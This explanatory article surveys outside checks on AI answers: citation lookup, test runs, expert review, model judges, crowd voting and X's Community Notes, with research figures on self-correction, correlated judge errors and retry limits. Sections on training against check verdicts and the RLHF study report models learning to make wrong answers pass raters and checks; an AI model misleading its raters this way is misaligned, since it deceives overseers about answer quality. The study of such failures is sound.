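# Checking AI answers from outside the model: crowd votes, expert review, test runs and citation lookup

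## What it means to check an AI answer from outside

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of what came before. People use these models to answer questions, draft reports and write code, but the results can be fluent but wrong. An outside check judges an AI answer using something other than the model that wrote it. The common checks are having a crowd vote on the answer, having an expert review it, running automated tests, and looking up the sources it cites.

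Suppose an official in a town's transport office asks a model for a one-page briefing on lowering the speed limit to 20 miles an hour. The model writes that injuries fell sharply in a neighbouring city after it lowered its limit, and cites a journal article. It also gives a figure, "injuries down 23%", which it calculated by writing a short script to process a table of yearly collision counts.

A citation lookup is the narrowest check here. Software searches a catalogue of publications for the article and compares its authors, year and title with the record. The official can find out within seconds if the article does not exist. But someone or something has to read an existing article to determine whether it supports the claim, meaning that it states or implies it.

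A programmer can check the script by running it on a small table with an obvious answer. If the table shows 200 injuries before the change and 150 after, the script should print 25%. A script that divides by the later count instead of the earlier one would print 33%. This kind of test can't show whether the collision counts were right.

A road-safety engineer can judge the claim in context. The engineer would ask whether councils lowered their speed limits just after an unusually bad year, since the numbers tend to fall after such a year whatever anyone does. But an engineer in a hurry may never open the article or run the script.

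If the office published the briefing, readers could vote on whether its central claim is misleading. Someone who lives in the neighbouring city might remember that the police changed how they record injuries that year, which the engineer might not know. Few voters would look at the code. The crowd, the engineer, the test and the lookup could all miss a mistyped number in the collision table.

### What goes in and what comes out

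An outside check requires the answer, the question that prompted it, and some evidence. The question matters because a correct answer to a different question is still a failure. The evidence matters more because without it a checker can judge only whether the answer is plausible, and language models are good at producing plausible text. The evidence may be a catalogue record, the behaviour of running code, or an engineer's knowledge of how cities choose their streets.

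The check then compares the answer with the evidence and accepts the answer, rejects it, corrects it, or escalates it to a check that takes more time or money. A citation lookup should escalate when the catalogue is offline or the article is behind a paywall, because it then has no grounds for accepting or rejecting the answer. Correction needs care because it creates a new, unchecked answer.

An acceptance also applies only to what the check examined. When a citation in a briefing passes, people very easily conclude that the whole briefing has passed.

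### Checking each answer, or auditing a sample

Much of the research people quote about checking AI answers describes audits rather than checks in this sense. In an audit, somebody grades a sample of answers and reports how good the system is.

In the best-known recent case, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy issues in 20%, according to the European Broadcasting Union's release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). Among Gemini's answers, 76% had a significant issue.

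The journalists' grades give a useful estimate of the base rate, the share of answers that are right before any check. It is about 55% if "right" means free of significant issues. But the grading didn't stop any answers from reaching readers. It also doesn't measure how many bad answers a journalist would catch on deadline, because the journalists' verdicts were the standard for deciding which answers were bad. The 45% figure is therefore not evidence that expert review works or that it fails.

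Software engineers make the same distinction between checks and audits, but call them guardrails and evaluators. hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, part of a question-and-answer guide for people who build AI products, describes a guardrail as sitting between the model and the user, where it can block, redact or regenerate an answer. An evaluator usually runs afterwards and feeds dashboards and regression tests, without stopping the original answer from going out. Guardrails typically have only a few milliseconds, so they tend to be simple rules, while evaluators can use slower and subtler methods. A method that works well in an audit may therefore be too slow to use as a check.

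### Why a second look by the same model is not enough

The simplest way to check an AI answer is to ask the model to review it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside feedback, and tests it by having the model answer, review its answer and answer again. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a set of common-sense questions. The wrong options in those questions often look relevant, and asking the model to reconsider seems to have pushed it towards them.

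Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to experimenters using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With this perfect outside check, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), found no earlier work in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, after large-scale extra training, or on tasks that suited it.

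This is now partly out of date. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models and found that, pooled across the models, a second pass in which the model checks its own answer raised scores on every benchmark. The gains were largest on SAT problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The second pass removed about 66% of the errors on these problems on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 76% to 94%. A SAT solution is hard to find but easy to verify by substituting the values into the formula. So self-checking helped most on a task where a few lines of ordinary code could have checked the answers without error.

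Results were weaker on other tests. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, for a small net loss. Gemini Pro, the strongest of the five models, gained only about a point on that set and on a set of expert-level questions. On SAT, by contrast, no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

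Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted repairs and spoilings across 29 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school maths and 9 of 26 on causal inference. The arithmetic explains why good models have more to lose. Let *a* be the share of answers that were right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

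change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

Llama-3.1-70B initially answered about 89% of the reading questions correctly. Revision corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its correct ones wrong, but accuracy fell by 1.1 points because the model started with far more correct answers than wrong ones. With the same two rates, a model that started at 50% would have gained about 15 points. At 90% initial accuracy, revision helps only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than nine times the share of correct answers it makes wrong.

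The errors that remain in strong models' answers may also be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and fixing it, and reports that two weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that better models make "deeper" mistakes. This hypothesis rests on few models, though it fits the small gains for Gemini Pro.

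Models sometimes leave errors in their own answers that they can correct elsewhere. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in the user's message and in the model's own reply. Fourteen models without special training in step-by-step reasoning often fixed the error when it appeared to be the user's but let it stand when it appeared to be their own. The shortfall averaged 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of that shortfall. Tsui attributes the pattern to training data, because ordinary instruction-tuning sets contain almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct itself, while data from reasoning models contain many. This may be related to the small gains for Gemini Pro, since Stav and colleagues suggest that a second pass adds less when a model already corrects itself while working out its first answer.

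The finding has encouraged the advice to have a model review its work in a fresh session, where the text no longer looks like its own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues for this. It may help somewhat, but another of Tsui's results suggests the benefit is limited. When Tsui took errors the models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

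Changing the framing cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use language as feedback, says that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, internal feedback cannot identify what is missing. If the model that wrote the speed-limit briefing was never given the neighbouring city's injury counts, rereading its claim will not reveal that the claim is false.

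A tool can supply the facts needed to check an answer. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had models check their answers with a search engine and then revise them. Across three question-answering sets, ChatGPT's score for overlap with the reference answers rose by 7.7 points on average, compared with about 2.3 points for the same procedure without the search engine. The effect was weaker in maths, where running the model's program in a code interpreter added only one or two points over the same procedure without it. For code repair, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes most of the improvement to the tests and little to the model's commentary on its own bugs.

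### Another model as the judge

A model judge is a language model that grades an answer, often one written by another model. It falls between the writer's review of its own answer and a database lookup. The judge is separate from the writer, so it counts as an outside check by the definition above, but what it adds is less certain. A test run shows how the code behaves, and a lookup retrieves a record. A judge that works from the same text, without tools or sources, adds only what it learned in training.

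Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested whether having one model review another's answers improves accuracy. They paired 12 open-weight models in 48 combinations and had each member of a pair review and rewrite the other's answers. Review beat the better of the two models in only 9 of 96 arrangements, and it cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as asking that model alone. The usual measure, which compares reviewed answers with the originals, can make review look more useful than it is. Qwen3-8B's review raised Llama-3.1-8B's maths accuracy by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B working alone was 6.4 points more accurate than the reviewed answers.

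The cause was anchoring. One question was how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. The answer is 11, one for each prime up to 31. Llama stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen got 11 by itself, but when it reviewed Llama's work, it wrote down the correct bound, copied Llama's list anyway, and answered 10. When the writer got a question wrong that the reviewer could solve alone, the final answer was right 40% of the time with the stronger model reviewing and 17% with the weaker one. Having the models answer independently and then choosing between their answers worked better and cost less.

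These models were fairly small and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the exact numbers may not hold for the strongest current systems. But the pattern also appears in larger models. Zhang and Shrestha cite an earlier coding study in which Claude's review raised the pass rate of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 71.6% to 89.7%, just short of the 91.4% Claude reached alone.

AI judges can also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Using a judge from a different supplier does not solve this problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok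 4.5 as judges and found that they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Accuracy, speed and cost

Three measures let us compare checks as different as a vote and a test run. The first is accuracy, which depends on how often the check makes each of two errors. A false accept is a wrong answer that the check accepts, and a false reject is a right answer that it rejects. Suppose 80 of 100 briefings are right and 20 are wrong, and a check rejects 4 of the right ones and accepts 5 of the wrong ones. Its false reject rate is 4 in 80, or 5%, and its false accept rate is 5 in 20, or 25%. It gave the correct verdict on 91 of the 100 briefings, only 11 more than a check that accepts everything would get right.

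Measuring false accepts requires knowing which answers are wrong, and one way to know is to plant the errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put 145 detectable errors into 55 research papers and asked two open-weight models to review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and figures. Both models are much weaker than the current best. The papers had human authors, but the method works equally well on AI answers.

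False rejects get much more attention in practice than in research, because users notice them. The hamel.dev guide describes teams that treat every false alarm from a guardrail as a product bug.

Speed is the time from answer to verdict. Cost is the money, computing and people's hours each verdict takes. Slower checks often cost more, but not always. The road-safety engineer may need only twenty minutes with the briefing but not get to it until Thursday. A second page of the guide, hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, uses similar measures to decide whether an evaluator can serve as a guardrail. The evaluator must be fast and cheap enough to run while the user waits, and its error rate must be tolerable.

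An improvement on one measure can leave another unchanged. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with a cheaper and faster kind of automatic grader. The language models repeated nearly all the mistakes that one such grader had made with confidence, and running the two kinds in sequence brought only small gains. A buyer who switched from language models to the cheaper kind would save time and money but still accept many of the same wrong answers.

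## How much a fallible check improves the answers that pass

Three numbers determine how much a check improves the answers people use: the base rate *p*, the share *s* of right answers the check accepts, and its false accept rate *f*.

Of all the answers, a fraction *p* × *s* are right and pass, and a fraction (1 − *p*) × *f* are wrong and pass. It follows that

share of accepted answers that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

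Suppose a check runs on 10,000 briefings like the one about speed limits, with *p* = 0.80, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.30. It accepts 7,600 of the 8,000 right briefings and 600 of the 2,000 wrong ones. About 93% of the accepted briefings are right, up from 80% before the check, but the check also rejects 400 right briefings.

The calculation is easier in odds. Before the check, the odds that a briefing is right are 4 to 1. Passing multiplies them by *s*/*f*, about 3.2 here, which gives nearly 13 to 1. A check that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves the odds unchanged, however many answers it rejects. Lowering *f* tends to help more than raising *s*. If this check accepted every right briefing, the share of passing briefings that are right would rise only from 92.7% to 93.0%, but halving *f* would raise it to 96.2%.

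Real checks can have a much worse ratio. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers to 500 maths problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. If 80% of answers were right before the check, only 88% of the accepted answers would be right. The judges are older than the best current models, but their *f* shows that a plausible-looking check can be very lenient.

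### When most rejections are false alarms

Suppose the model improves until 99% of its briefings are right, while the check's error rates stay the same. The check now accepts 9,405 of the 9,900 right briefings and 30 of the 100 wrong ones, so 99.7% of accepted briefings are right. But 495 of the 565 briefings it rejects are also right. False alarms make up about 88% of its rejections, up from 22%, because right briefings now outnumber wrong ones by much more than before.

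Someone has to review the rejected briefings, or the office loses good work. If each review takes twenty minutes, the reviewer finds a real error about every 26 minutes at the old base rate and about every 2 hours and 40 minutes at the new one. The 99.7% figure depends on the reviewer staying careful through hundreds of rejections. A reviewer who approved every rejected briefing unread would be right 88% of the time and would seldom see a sign that anything was wrong. But the 70 errors the check caught would go out, and the share of right briefings in use would fall back to 99.0%, the same as with no check.

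Without a reviewer or a second attempt, a check that rejects correct answers can reduce the number of problems solved. Iyengar studied a coding agent that had one attempt at each of a set of real software repairs. Discarding the patches that a model judge scored below 0.5 cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct.

### Adding a second check

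Suppose the office goes back to the model with a base rate of 80% and requires each briefing to pass two checks, both with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.30. If the checks' errors are independent, their acceptance rates multiply, so both accept a right briefing 90.25% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. They pass 7,220 right briefings and 180 wrong ones, so about 98% of accepted briefings are right. The office now rejects 780 right briefings, compared with 400 under one check.

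If the second check makes exactly the same errors as the first, it accepts the same 8,200 briefings, and the share of them that are correct stays at 93%.

For most pairs of checks, the correlation *r* between their errors lies between 0, where the errors coincide no more often than by chance, and 1, where they always coincide. If each check accepts a wrong answer with probability *f*, both accept it with probability *f*² + *r* × *f*(1 − *f*). Replacing *f* with *s*, the probability that each check accepts a right answer, gives the probability that both accept a right answer.

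| Correlation between the two checks' errors | Right briefings accepted | Wrong briefings accepted | Share of accepted that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 7,600 | 600 | 92.7% |
| 0 | 7,220 | 180 | 97.6% |
| 0.2 | 7,296 | 264 | 96.5% |
| 0.4 | 7,372 | 348 | 95.5% |
| 0.6 | 7,448 | 432 | 94.5% |
| 1 | 7,600 | 600 | 92.7% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second check delivers a bit over a third of the improvement that the independent calculation promises.

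### How much language models share their errors

The correlations measured between model judges span much of the range in that table. Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open-weight models two styles of prompt, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.21. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average was 0.56, although each was right 91% to 93% of the time. In the same tests, frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

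Better models seem to share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on a leaderboard where most questions had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, against about 13% expected by chance. This agreement was more common between models from the same company or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models even after allowing for both factors. An office that replaces its judge with a better model may get one that makes fewer errors but shares more of them with the model that writes its briefings.

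This overlap raises *f*, because a judge that would have made the same mistake tends to mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated stronger models, whose right answers they sometimes could not recognise.

A common way to express the loss is to convert a panel into a number of independent votes. With *n* judges and an average correlation *r*,

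effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in one household tend to answer alike. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so a panel whose votes have a correlation of 0.4 is never worth more than 2.5 independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

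Kohli's figures for human annotators are higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets. The comparison is biased towards the humans, because the benchmark's "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. People also disagree about many of the items. Still, the figures are some reason to think that a person adds more to a model's verdict than another model does.

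A panel can be useful even when it is worth few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 votes, and the panel still beat every individual judge. In Kohli's tests, however, the best judge matched or beat the panel. Hossain and colleagues caution that effective votes measure how much averaging steadies the result and do not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In their data, frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with each other, so a mixed panel of eleven was worth 3.8 votes. That panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier judges from different companies were worth only 1.4 votes but were right 93.3% of the time.

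Majority voting can make a check slightly more lenient. On the 500 maths problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. Moving from one verdict to a majority of nine raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the eight extra calls did not improve the ratio *s*/*f*. On a set of expert-level science questions, where most wrong answers did not get past most judges, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

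Even there, a forecast based on average rates was too high. It used the same *s* and *f* for every question, although judges did worse on harder ones. It predicted that the extra verdicts would add 10.0 points when the system could choose among 64 answers, but they added only 4.8.

### Why retrying has a ceiling

When a check rejects an answer, software can have the model generate new ones until one passes. Given enough computing power, this looks like a way to get reliable answers from an unreliable model.

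On a hard question with *p* = 0.10 and a good check with *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.05, each attempt has a 10% chance of being right and passing, and a 4.5% chance of being wrong and passing. An accepted answer is therefore right about 69% of the time (10/14.5). The number of earlier attempts doesn't change this, because every attempt has the same chances.

Retries do raise the chance that something passes. Let *a* be the chance that a single attempt passes, which is 14.5% here. Iyengar gives the probability of ending up with a right answer after *N* attempts as

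(*ps* / *a*) × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*)

After ten attempts, the user has a right answer 55% of the time, a wrong answer 25% of the time and no answer 20% of the time. After thirty attempts, the user has a right answer 68% of the time, a wrong answer 31% of the time and no answer 1% of the time.

The argument comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used short programming tasks with two sets of tests: an ordinary set as the check, and a much larger set to judge which programs were actually correct. Programs that passed the ordinary tests failed the larger set more often when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited retries, some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

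Accuracy among accepted answers has a lower ceiling on harder questions. With the same check and *p* = 0.01, only 17% of accepted answers are right, and if the model can never solve the problem, every accepted answer is wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks passed early and left the hard ones for later rounds. The growth was steep for some models and slow for others. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with free computing.

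A check with no false accepts has no such ceiling, and Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as the example. A small *f* also does little harm over a few attempts. Iyengar shows that over *N* attempts, false accepts reduce the chance of ending with a right answer by at most *N* × *f*. With *f* = 0.05 and two attempts, the loss is at most 10 percentage points.

Some checks produce a score, so the system can generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Dorner et al. (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, proved that this method and retrying until an answer passes reach the same accuracy with unlimited computing, though retrying does better on a fixed computing budget. They also found that results at low budgets generally cannot predict results at high ones. The accuracy of the top-scoring answer depends on how often the very highest scores go to right answers. Iyengar found that picking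 the answer with the highest combined score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on the maths problems, against about 81% using the judges' verdicts. On the science questions it gave about 43%, worse than asking a single judge.

Taking the model's most common answer is an alternative to checking, but when that answer is wrong, more attempts only make it more certain to win the vote, as Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts*. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B eventually produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of maths problems, but the accuracy of voting among its answers stayed near 43%. Without a good check, nobody could pick out many of the right answers the model could produce.

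Resubmitting the same wrong answer is even riskier if the verdict varies, as it can with a model judge or a different reviewer each time. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case where each review has a 1 in 4 chance of accepting a particular wrong answer. The chance that at least one of three independent reviews accepts it is 37 in 64, or about 58%. An office that lets staff resubmit a rejected briefing unchanged should use that figure for *f*.

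### Training a model on a check's verdicts

Developers also use checks to train models, by generating many answers and adjusting the model to produce more like the ones that pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the acceptance formula to training examples chosen this way. A weaker model leaves a larger share of wrong examples among those that pass, and in the formula, generating more answers doesn't change that share. With *p* = 0.10, *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.05, 31% of the training examples would be wrong.

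Training rewards any answer that passes, right or wrong, so it can raise the pass rate in two ways. The model may get more answers right, which raises *p*, or its wrong answers may pass more often, which raises *f*. Suppose a model starts with *p* = 0.50, *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.10. It passes 55% of the time, and 91% of its accepted answers are right. If training raises *f* to 0.40 while *p* stays the same, it passes 70% of the time, but only 71% of its accepted answers are right. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see a 15-point improvement. Choosing between two models by their pass rates carries the same risk.

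People who rate answers are also a check, and the best-known measurement of how they perform comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues trained small models against automatic stand-ins for human approval, then had people judge the answers, with three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% in two versions of the passage task, and from 30% to 48% for programs.

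Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute what caused this. They examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The stand-in rater did not see the passage. A model can hardly learn to be right under these conditions, so training mainly rewards it for sounding right. When they supplied the full text, used a newer model and made some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

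Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings. They found that once they used the newer model and made the other changes, reward no longer rose as accuracy fell, even with the shortened passages. So the missing text isn't the whole explanation. By their account, Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, as part of a realistic rating setup. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The human ratings remain good evidence that *f* can differ greatly between two versions of a model, but they are weak evidence for how much ordinary training raises it.

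*f* can also change when a developer switches to a better model. Across 17 models on one set of programming tasks, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs passing the ordinary tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found more wrong programs among the accepted work of weaker models. Both findings can hold because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, even if each one is more likely to pass. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, against about 3% of the strong one's.

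An *f* measured on last year's model may therefore be much too low for this year's. For checks that produce a score, Iyengar found that resetting the threshold for each model partly fixes this. With a fixed threshold, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed more often than those from a smaller one under 16 of 19 scoring models. When the threshold was reset for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, this happened under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold to reset, so its owner would have to add tests that catch the new errors.

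## Crowd voting

The simplest crowd check is a majority vote. Five people read the speed-limit briefing, each decides whether its central claim is right, and the office accepts the claim if at least three say yes. If each voter is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, exactly three are right 31% of the time, four 36% and all five 17%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 25 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

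Real voters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each voter has an 80% chance of judging an ordinary claim correctly, but one claim in five is deceptive, and each voter has only a 30% chance of judging those correctly. Each voter is right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 79% of the time, and adding more voters raises that to only about 80%, because a larger crowd is more likely to get the deceptive claims wrong. Panels of model judges lose accuracy in the same way.

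A crowd vote can also give some voters more weight than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to do this when nobody knows the right answers. The method first treats the majority's answers as true and estimates how often each voter departs from them. It then recounts the votes, giving more weight to voters with fewer apparent errors, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing.

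A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of their verdict by 9, and a vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Five of the weaker raters, if they agree and their errors are independent, multiply the odds by about 7.6, so the one good rater narrowly outvotes them. But the method estimates each rater's accuracy only from how often they agree with other raters. If most voters don't know that the neighbouring city's police changed how they record injuries, the one who does know will look unreliable, and their vote will count for less.

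### Requiring agreement across a divide

Majority votes also fail when one side of an argument outnumbers the other. X (formerly Twitter) built Community Notes to deal with this. Volunteers write short notes with sources to go under misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a method called a bridging algorithm.

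Since September 2025, X has let software as well as people write Community Notes, though only people can rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that by June 2026 the Community Writer, a program built by the Community Notes team, was producing 52% of the notes that X displayed. This makes Community Notes an unusually large live test of a crowd checking AI text.

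Raters mark a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm then fits a formula to all the ratings at once, which Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out as

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater term measures how generously a person rates in general. The software infers the two viewpoints, which are numbers, from who has agreed with whom, without asking anyone's politics. In practice they line up closely with left and right. The software uses viewpoints to explain as much of the ratings as it can, so the note term holds only the approval that viewpoint and generosity don't explain. Under the basic rule described in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), X publishes a note if its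 note term is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In a made-up example, 80 raters have viewpoint +1 and 20 have viewpoint −1, all are equally generous, and the overall mean is 0.20. A partisan note averages 0.95 from the larger camp and 0.05 from the smaller. Under the formula, 0.20 + note term + note viewpoint must equal 0.95, and 0.20 + note term − note viewpoint must equal 0.05. The note term is therefore 0.30 and the note viewpoint is 0.45.

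| | Larger camp's rating | Smaller camp's rating | Average of all 100 | Note viewpoint | Note term | Does X display it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.30 | No |
| Plain note | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Yes |

The partisan note is more popular, but it fails.

X also makes a note wait at least 30 minutes for more ratings, and up to 180 if a second model predicts that it would lose its helpful status, according to a March 2025 version of X's ranking guide. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that raters build up a record, which improves when their ratings match a note's eventual status and worsens when they don't. People need a good enough record before they can write notes. Raters who are good at spotting broadly helpful notes get more weight, according to X's documentation page *Contributor Scores*.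 For most notes, only ratings made before the first verdict count towards a rater's record, so raters can't improve it by copying the published result. The record still measures agreement with the crowd's verdict, so it has the same weakness as Dawid and Skene's method.

### AI notes that people rated higher and X displayed less

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It took posts that users had flagged, searched the web and X with Grok-4-fast, and used GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note and to write it. It skipped 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to see them as misleading, and 6.9% because it found too little evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521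 raters.

The raters preferred the AI notes. Politically neutral raters gave human notes about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and AI notes about 0.10 more. The gap was nearly the same among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The preference was also modest when one person rated both kinds of note on the same post. The ratings were equal in 71.0% of those comparisons, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2%.

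Even so, X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones.

The late submission of AI notes seems to explain much of this. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, while people could write notes whenever they liked. On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes were submitted before the AI note. Earlier notes get more exposure, and so more ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings, and the median AI note had 22.

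The number of ratings matters because the algorithm pulls every note term towards zero, to avoid drawing strong conclusions from little data. The pull is equally strong for every note, so it has less effect on notes with more ratings. Suppose a note's ratings point to a note term of 0.50, and the pull has the same effect as eight extra ratings at zero (a figure invented for this example). With 51 ratings, the term is 0.50 × 51/59, or 0.43, and X displays the note. If fewer people see the note and it gets only 22 equally favourable ratings, the term is 0.50 × 22/30, or 0.37, and X doesn't display it.

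Li and Bakker tested this by recomputing the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. That left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes now had a higher average score than the human notes, 0.21 against 0.18. With so few ratings per note, only 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes passed the threshold, a difference that could be due to chance.

Timing may not be the full explanation. About half the posts with an AI note had no human note, and fewer people may have cared about those posts. Raters who criticised an AI note were also more likely to say that the post didn't need a note (36.6%, against 25.7% for human notes). This often happened when the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

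*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 paper from the US think tank R Street, reports the opposite result. It covers all 423,915 notes written in the seven months from September 2025. The 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them, and X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of the human ones.

The difference probably arises because AI writers and people write notes on different posts. AI writers are limited to posts that users have flagged, while people can write about any post. Many human notes concern cryptocurrency spam, and 17.6% say that the post is not misleading. Li and Bakker looked only at flagged posts that an AI writer had also written about, and X displayed 18.02% of the human notes on those posts, about twice the rate for human notes in general. R Street's totals are therefore weak evidence that AI writers do better than people given the same post. Li and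 Bakker's ratings are better evidence, though they cover only one AI writer.

### Notes that never get a verdict

Most notes get neither a "helpful" nor a "not helpful" verdict. In R Street's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were still labeled "needs more ratings". Some notes with this label have too few raters. According to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs at least 10 to be displayed. Others may have dozens of ratings, but mostly from one side, so the algorithm holds them back.

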